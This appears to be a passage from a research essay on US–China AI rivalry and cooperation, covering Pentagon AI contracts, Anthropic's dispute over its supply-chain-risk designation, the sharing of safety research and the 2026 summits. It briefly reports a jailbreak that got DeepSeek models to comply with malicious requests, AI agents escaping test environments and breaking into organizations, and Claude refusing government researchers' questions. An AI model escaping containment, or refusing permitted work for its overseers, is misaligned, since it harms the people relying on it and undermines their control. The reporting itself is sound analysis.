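In February 2025, Google deleted its promise not to work on weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, publicly gave the global competition for leadership in AI as a reason, and wrote that democracies should lead. Google's competitors had also entered the defence market by then, so the explanation may have been both sincere and commercially convenient.

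### What the contracts were worth

The Pentagon gave OpenAI its award in June 2025 and the other three theirs on 14 July. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said the companies would develop AI agents for various military tasks. Its head, Doug Matty, said that AI was transforming the Pentagon's ability to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". The companies described the work more mildly. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence, and said that every use had to comply with its policies. Seven years after Maven, Kelly (2025), a vice president of Google's public sector business, presented the award as part of a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

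The table compares the contracts with revenue. Each percentage assumes the Pentagon spends the full amount in one year, so the real shares are probably smaller.

| Company | Contract | Annual revenue | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About $9 million (press reports) | $137 billion (Alphabet, its parent) | Less than 0.01% |
| Google, 2025 | Up to $200 million | $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | 0.06% |
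| OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $200 million | $10 billion, annualized | 2% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to $200 million | Over $5 billion, annualized | 4% |
| xAI, 2025 | Up to $200 million | About $500 million (press estimate) | 40% |

The OpenAI revenue figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025), which also reports that the $800 million total depended on the Pentagon taking up every option. The Pentagon seems to have spent much less so far. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, valued OpenAI's agreement at $200 million but committed only $1,999,998 when it signed. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, still showed a total of $2.0 million in March 2026. At its 2025 revenue rate, OpenAI took in that much in under two hours. The HigherGov record covers only this agreement and would not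 include later or classified work.

Defence revenue therefore can't explain why Google, OpenAI or Anthropic changed course, but it might explain xAI's decision. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that xAI announced its contract together with a new division to sell to government. The other companies may have been thinking of later sales. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* describes government and defence as a potential source of growth for AI companies, and Google employees had discussed in leaked emails how Maven might grow to $250 million a year. Companies also need the government's goodwill for data centres, export licences and light regulation, all of which are worth far more than these contracts. A company could have any of these motives whatever it believes about China.

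### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's leaders use the language of national security themselves, so if that language were enough to make a company accept military work, Anthropic should have been easy to persuade. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China, and Anthropic released Claude Gov, a version of Claude for government customers, in June 2025 (Rock-Torcivia, 2025, *OpenAI given $200 million contract with Department of Defense*).

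Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to describe how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that using AI to defend democracies was existentially important, but that current systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

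The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it would put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose Anthropic prohibited. The dispute was therefore mostly over whether a private company or the government should set such limits.

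On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in his department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a label officials normally apply to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

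Refusing cost Anthropic little in government sales. Its IPO prospectus put government contracts at less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about $180 million a day, so the whole Pentagon contract was worth little more than one day's revenue. The refusal may also have brought in customers, since Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

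The label was more expensive because it also affected companies that sold to the Pentagon and used Claude in that work. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering.

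### Two courts and one set of facts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not turn a contract dispute into a campaign against the company's other business.

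On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains why the two rulings are compatible. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a military system, while the second law, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who might, so the appeals judges did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile.

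The D.C. Circuit judges accepted that Claude might fail the armed forces at a critical moment. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence for this, which included an agency whose researchers could not get Claude to answer their questions, and a warning from the company that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people would die if the model stopped cooperating during a battle. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov once it was in use. The judges were satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

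The case follows the steps of securitization theory closely. Hegseth named a threat to national security and took an exceptional measure. He also skipped procedures that the 2018 law requires before an exclusion, an omission the appeals court excused as harmless. In the theory's terms, the courts were an audience for the claim, and one accepted it while another rejected a version of it. The Pentagon can stop buying a product for almost any reason, but Hegseth needed a finding of risk to national security to make its contractors remove Claude. In this case security language did less to persuade a company to work for the Pentagon than to make the consequences of refusing more severe.

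That does not prove that the rivalry with China was the cause. A department that wanted full control of a tool it depended on would have been angry in any case, and the appeals court concluded that a rejected contract term, rather than Anthropic's public warnings about AI, had prompted the order. The Pentagon did need Claude, and used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the critics' favour, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that the push for military AI lowers safety standards, and here a supplier was penalised for insisting on a stricter one.

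As of late November the exclusion was still in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two recorded in the court's opinion.

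### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, but it is a committee. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice-President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members.

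Clayton's stated reasoning is a clear example of national securitization. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that the main danger came from America's adversaries (reprinted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Days earlier, he had called super intelligence "a national security issue" and rejected a pause (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). He compared the government's task to its role in early aviation, when it promoted both flying and safety. AI companies benefit from this approach because the Force's charter calls for addressing threats while avoiding overregulation.

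The Force does little to explain why companies took up defence work, because they had done so before it existed. It could hinder cooperation, because Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, now also sits on a body whose job is to keep America ahead. But it could also help, because its charter includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. The incident channel would depend on domestic reporting rules, and the Force might recommend some. It has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027.

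### What these ties would mean for an agreement

Armed forces usually run classified work on closed networks, so foreign inspectors could visit a company's commercial data centres without entering military ones. But the military may use a model closely related to the company's commercial one, and anyone who learned how to make the commercial version fail would also learn something about the military version. The Pentagon would therefore have good reason to keep a Chinese inspector, or even a neutral one, from seeing its suppliers' test results.

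Keeping AI companies out of defence work would remove only part of the obstacle to inspection, because Washington evidently cares about what a model can do, whether or not its maker has a defence contract. Michael says that the Pentagon doesn't use Anthropic's Claude for war, but he has also called the company's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it is so good at finding weaknesses in software. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another new model, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all its customers until the department relented.

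A rival also has to judge these ties from the outside. A Chinese planner looking at OpenAI's 2025 agreement would have seen an announcement of up to $200 million to help American forces keep their advantage. A public database entry shows $2 million, but a cautious planner would assume that the real spending was secret and prepare for the larger figure. This is a security dilemma, and the Pentagon's language makes it worse.

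The Anthropic dispute might also make Beijing doubt American companies' promises, since a government that can punish a supplier for its terms of use might also demand that a company break its Seoul pledge. When Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in military decisions, the Pentagon was still in court over its dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on something similar. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how much weight to give the understanding. The same official could also notice that an American judge had ruled against the Pentagon, a check on the government that China lacks.

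Chinese developers probably have less room to refuse. Xi has made sharing technology between companies and the armed forces a national strategy, and a 2017 law requires every organization to support state intelligence work. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul pledge, on a trade blacklist for helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu disputed the allegation. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was assisting the military and appeared more than 150 times in its procurement records. American officials have an interest in making such claims, and many of those records may only show that military units wanted to run DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

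Some Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to avoid ties with the military. In January 2024 the technology company Baidu lost more than a tenth of its market value in a day after a newspaper linked its chatbot to a military research laboratory. Baidu denied any partnership. Investors probably feared American sanctions, which can cut a Chinese company off from chips and foreign customers.

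Inspectors would face the same difficulty in both countries, with even less public information about the Chinese side. Negotiators could avoid this difficulty by exempting military models, but that would create the same loophole that the Council of Europe's convention has.

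## Sharing AI safety research across borders

If a rival's laboratory publishes how it tests its models, researchers can learn its methods without visiting. A government therefore gives up less by sharing safety research than by admitting inspectors. But research that makes one country's AI safer may make another's more powerful, and a government that sees AI as a matter of national survival will probably worry about that first. In the early 1960s, American officials faced a similar choice about whether to help the Soviet Union put locks on its nuclear weapons.

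### Locks on the enemy's weapons

In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases where allied aircraft carried American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with them, recalled a single young American with a rifle guarding armed planes that belonged to another country's air force. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed a lock, which became known as a permissive action link, that kept a bomb from arming until somebody entered a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

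Kennedy's officials wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders would endanger Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks at an international arms control conference in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues, who treat the case as a precedent for AI, say the United States shared the basic designs. Soviet forces later had code locks, though it is hard to tell how much the Americans contributed.

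Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether such transfers succeed depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. The early locks were simple. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block the arming circuit, they could design one themselves, and the Americans could explain the idea without describing a warhead. Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them, and a useful explanation would have revealed part of the weapon's design. Complex technology also involves skills that nobody has fully written down, so scientists have to work together to pass them on.

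American and Russian scientists built that kind of trust slowly. In 1988 experts from each country measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly, and the United States supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit and equipment for guarding nuclear material. Most of this help did not involve the warheads themselves, so neither side had to show the other what was inside them.

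Similar contacts with Chinese weapons scientists began in the mid-1990s but broke off by 1999, after a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving Pakistan advanced locks after September 2001 but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch, as Chinese regulators later suspected of Nvidia's chips. The United States paid for fences, surveillance equipment and training instead.

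These are only a few cases, and the effect of trust is hard to separate from the state of the rivalry, because the United States got on far better with Russia in the 1990s than with the Soviet Union in 1962. The early locks are the strongest evidence for Ding's view, because the United States shared them with its chief enemy in one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Both countries gained without losing an important secret. Alarm over Cuba may have made the offer more urgent, but Kennedy had ordered the locks four months before the crisis.

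Even a lock on a weapon could have military value, because American commanders who worried less about losing control of their weapons could keep more of them spread among allied forces.

### What safety research gives away

Some AI safety research has commercial side effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped invent, trains a model to behave as people want by using their ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell.

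Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways joint safety research can go wrong. It can make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival more than one's own side. It can reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks if the partners are studying how AI might attack them. A partner can also exploit its access, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They consider these risks for four kinds of research and find that cooperation is easier on some parts of each than on others.

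| Kind of work | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computation a training run used | Tools that depend on details of each country's chips |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices for national security systems |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | A shared cluster of computers |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of skill at cyberattacks, and ways to draw out a model's full abilities |

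Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the safer subjects for joint research overall, because a verification method usually checks a claim the owner has already made and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Partners can also limit in advance what an instrument reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining danger is that a partner plants a weakness in the verification tool to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

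Sharing evaluations is riskier because measuring a dangerous ability properly requires getting the model's best performance. A change in the prompt's wording can help. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. A tester who publishes such a technique to help others measure danger also shows them how to get better performance from their own models.

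Bucknall and colleagues reason about the risks without measuring them and leave the benefits for others to study, so some of the safest subjects may be the least useful. A test for bias reveals little to a rival. After the Hugging Face break-in, a government would most want to know how agents escape from closed test environments, but a full answer might show a rival where to attack. A common definition of an incident is both safe and useful, since the American and Chinese governments would need one for their incident channel to work.

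### New names for the testing institutes

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its remit narrowed, although Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. There is little sign that it became more secretive. In July 2025 it worked with partners including Canada's AI safety institute to launch a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It still lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect, for free. It withholds some details of its tests, but it also did so under its old name. In May 2024 it published results for five models without naming them.

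The American institute changed more when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new tasks included helping companies develop voluntary security standards, working with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and looking for back doors in adversaries' AI systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

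Three months later the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report added to public knowledge about safety, since anyone could read it, including Chinese engineers who wanted to fix the weakness. But warning customers off a rival's product is much less cooperative than exchanging findings with the rival.

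The center changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September, Trump had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which he thought would solve a branding problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

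CAISSI still makes some of its work public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with the center and tested about thirty frontier models on it. The best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Scale published these findings but withheld the test data, because models learn the answers to widely available tests. A university laboratory with no security role might withhold its data for the same reason.

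Future decisions about what to publish may rest more with the White House. In October it planned to bring in three of CAISSI's senior officials, who would report to its science and cybersecurity directors, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An unnamed official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move would bring the testers closer to officials whose priority is American leadership, though it would not necessarily mean more secrecy.

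### The network drops "safety" and keeps its members

At its launch in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it wanted to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network left out China, the main rival, even before it dropped "safety" from its name. Three months after the launch, China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

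For the launch, members pilot-tested a Meta model using British and Singaporean software. They wanted to find out whether institutes running the same test would get comparable results, because small differences in method can prevent this. Two more exercises in 2025 covered testing in different languages and testing AI agents. The United States does not seem to have taken part in the exercise on agents.

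In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate the group, and explained its purpose mainly in terms of public trust and the adoption of AI. All ten members stayed. The new wording may have helped to keep the Trump administration in the group, since its officials could defend measurement at home more easily than safety.

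The network has arguably produced more since it changed its name. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it announced its first joint guidance for independent evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out what a model can do, and keep records. Canada's institute separately proposed that evaluators publish the purpose and method of each test but withhold jailbreak techniques and the data from tests on weapons and cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues draw a similar line between what to share and what to withhold. However, guidance on measuring a danger does not commit any government to act on the results.

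### Barriers for researchers

American export rules generally don't cover published research, so Chinese and American scientists may write a paper together. They do cover some unpublished technology, and showing it to a Chinese citizen, even in an American laboratory, can count as an export to China. A joint study of an unreleased model is therefore much harder to arrange than a joint paper. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may also ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and research topics against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items.

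Some safety findings stay secret because of their subject. In October 2024, before either institute dropped "safety" from its name, Biden's national security memorandum asked the Energy Department to test AI models for nuclear risks and the National Security Agency to test them for cyber risks, both in classified settings. Officials can still share part of what they know. In 2025 the Energy Department's nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear weapons, and the company used it to build a filter for dangerous requests. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers, who could then build similar filters without learning weapons secrets.

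US–China collaboration on AI research peaked in 2019 and has declined since, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, whose analysis of 1.4 million publications is reported in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The extinction statement came four years after the peak, so alarm about AI cannot have started the decline. Other causes fit the date better. In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, and visa restrictions and the pandemic followed.

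In safety research, too, strong international links came under growing strain. China was the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers from 2017 through 2022, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although Americans wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

Fear stops some exchanges that the law allows. Ren Mengye of New York University told *The Wire China* that colleagues wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said he now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Chinese authorities have discouraged contact too. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

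### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 a mistake over sanctions showed how easily the remaining cooperation can be damaged. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, belongs to a California foundation that must obey American sanctions law. On 23 March it published rules for its December meeting in Sydney that barred papers from sanctioned institutions and linked to a government database of them. The database covered far more than the people and companies with whom Americans may do almost no business. It also included Huawei, SenseTime and others whose shares Americans may not buy, a restriction that does not cover publishing research.

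China had provided more papers than the United States at the previous year's conference, and Tsinghua University had provided the most of any institution. Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned and that the China Computer Federation had called for disengagement unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*) and stopped funding travel to the conference. Some researchers outside China also objected, including a computer scientist in Singapore who refused to review papers.

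On 27 March NeurIPS apologized, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and limited the rule to the narrower list, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The association still refused to count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work. Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit because they feared for their careers, and officials began asking the organizers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organizing committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Indonesia had made a similar complaint when it withheld its virus samples.

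Emergency framing affected the rule only indirectly, because the US government had justified many of the underlying sanctions on Chinese companies on national security grounds. Nobody involved had declared an AI emergency, and the rule did not single out safety research. A cautious lawyer or conference organizer can extend such sanctions further than any official intended. Governments can prevent some of this by explicitly protecting academic work. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that in 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

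Government testers also meet alongside research conferences. The network of institutes held its San Diego meeting alongside NeurIPS and its Seoul meeting alongside another machine learning conference. So if Chinese and Western conferences split, Chinese scientists would lose one of the easiest ways to meet the testers informally.

### Exchanges that continued

The scientific report that governments promised at Bletchley has continued despite later changes of government. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Bengio told *Time* magazine that the United States declined to back the second report, although China remained involved. The report mostly reviews published research, so governments could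 support it without revealing secrets. The US refusal therefore looks more like a political choice than a precaution against leaks.

The *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025 came out three months after the Paris summit, where governments had lost interest in severe risks. More than 100 researchers from American and Chinese universities and several leading companies agreed on priorities for safety research in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems already in use. The document emphasizes subjects in which competitors share an interest, as rival aircraft makers do in preventing crashes.

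The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they recommended research on verification. The Beijing statement compared the danger with nuclear catastrophe and called on humanity to coordinate again. This makes the dialogues the clearest case of humanity securitization accompanying scientific exchange. But the organizers invited people who already took the danger seriously, so the dialogues show only that shared alarm can bring scientists together, and are little evidence of whether it would move a sceptical government.

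The Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues, also published the November 2026 paper on verification by Shih and colleagues. Its twelve authors include Ding and Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity policy. Chinese and American specialists could therefore still work together on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues had judged among the safest subjects for cooperation. Shih and colleagues want public authorities and companies to take part, because outside researchers cannot decide on their own what a laboratory may show a rival.

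## Separating the effect of words from US–China rivalry

The United States and China would distrust each other even if nobody had ever warned about AI. That distrust could explain both why officials talk of a race and why they have agreed on so little, without the talk itself affecting cooperation. The order of events can help test this, as can comparing periods when the language differed but the rivalry was the same.

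### What came before the warnings

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Within a year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned them about Chinese competitors. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

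The plan itself set what looks like an ordinary industrial target. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that it aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, about $190 billion in today's money, while one forecast puts the American market that year at $224 billion. But a target published in 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now, and governments don't have to publish their most ambitious plans.

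On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, giving China's military modernization as the main reason. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and the extinction statement followed in May 2023. The public warnings of 2023 therefore cannot have caused the chip controls or the rivalry behind them.

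The order of events gives less support to the view that words never matter, because national securitization also came before the controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Some of those involved had also thought about extinction long before 2023. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traces the controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. He may have supported the controls for purely military reasons. Still, the same small group of people was already concerned about both humanity and China, so it is hard to divide events into a clear before and after.

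Roussel and colleagues argue the opposite, based on timing. They take the move from expert alarm in 2023 to a network of testing institutes by 2025 as a sign that fear of losing control of AI drives state policy. That fear may have helped to produce the institutes. But Washington also tightened its chip controls twice during that period, and by the same reasoning the alarm would explain the tighter controls too.

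### Four summits

The American and Chinese presidents have met often enough since 2024 to allow a rough comparison. The two countries were rivals throughout, but American leaders' language about AI changed a good deal.

| Meeting | How American leaders talked about AI beforehand | Trade and chips | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Mostly as a risk to manage, though also as a lead to keep | Chip controls tightened 16 days later | Written statement on nuclear decisions |
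| Busan, October 2025 | As a race for "global dominance" | One-year trade truce; some chip sales allowed again | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | As a catastrophic risk and as a race | Trade truce extended | Dialogue and incident channel agreed |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | As both | Chip controls tightened three days earlier | Spoken understanding on military decisions |

The Busan and Washington meetings are the most useful pair to compare. Trump and Xi led the delegations at both, and both produced a trade truce. AI safety was absent from the results of the first and prominent in those of the second, so neither the rivalry nor the truce alone can explain the difference. Between the meetings, AI agents broke into outside organizations and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The comparison suggests that something about AI changed the agenda, but it cannot show whether the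 break-ins or the warnings did so, because both came in the same summer.

Chip controls did not consistently tighten as talk of a race grew more open. Such talk was most open in 2025, when the first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan said that the country was in a race for global dominance. That same year, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China and then approved the stronger H200. Both the Biden and Trump administrations spoke of winning a race, but Biden's officials reasoned that America would win by keeping chips from China, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, reasoned that it would win if the world ran on American technology, including Chinese AI systems running on American chips.

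This is a problem for critics who expect race talk to push policy in a predictable direction, and it fits the realist view that governments choose words to suit their policies. But both administrations cited the race as a reason to act, and neither concluded from it that the US should agree on limits with Beijing. Race talk may therefore rule out some policies without determining which of the others a government adopts.

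Chip controls also did not stop officials from talking. The Biden administration tightened them in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a month before Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Each government seems able to continue some cooperation while competing, at least when cooperation requires it to give up little.

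Scientists cooperated more than officials during the same rivalry. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a political freeze during which the two governments did not coordinate on rules, standards or enforcement, while joint research on AI governance grew. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI. Researchers and officials faced the same rivalry and heard the same speeches, so neither can fully explain why researchers cooperated more. Part of the reason is that researchers had less to lose by talking.

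### A week in November 2026

On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States had signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), the signatories promised to protect AI supply chains, stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and act together against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices". American officials usually use the second phrase to mean China. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that the State Department says was not meant to isolate any one country.

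On Monday Washington tightened its chip controls. That day Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, criticized closed and exclusive groupings but said the two governments were still in touch about the leaders' meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On Wednesday Xi greeted Trump at the airport, breaking with nearly five decades of practice, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On Thursday the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI.

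The four views lead to different expectations for a week like this.

Advocates of alarm would expect leaders to put the shared danger first after a summer of warnings. The leaders did pledge to work together, which is the easiest kind of cooperation, but they agreed on no limits or inspections, and Washington still tightened its controls.

Contact with Beijing was more frequent than in 2025, although talk of rivals and of being first was common in Washington that autumn. Critics would expect such talk to make contact harder. Their prediction was more accurate on chips and supply chains, where Washington cited national security and made no concessions.

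Sears's theory allows for a mixed result, because American leaders were describing AI as a danger to humanity and to the nation at the same time. The United States and China cooperated on accidents, which threaten both countries, and competed over chips, which each wants for itself. The theory describes this well, but a mixture of the two descriptions of danger would have fitted almost any outcome, so the case is a weak test of the theory.

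The realist prediction came closest. Rivals should agree where they give up little and protect whatever affects their relative power, and both governments did roughly that. Realists have more trouble with the details, because anyone who explains that week by a single American interest has to specify whose interest it was. The Straits Times reports that officials in Beijing saw divisions within the Trump administration behind the new curbs, and that the Treasury and State departments had helped to draft them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the AI talks with China, was therefore also partly responsible for curbs that threatened those talks.

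Bessent's case also shows that a change of tone may be weak evidence. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. By September he was negotiating an incident channel with China. He may have changed his mind, or he may have believed all along that the United States should both set the standard and have such a channel.

### Whether China was racing

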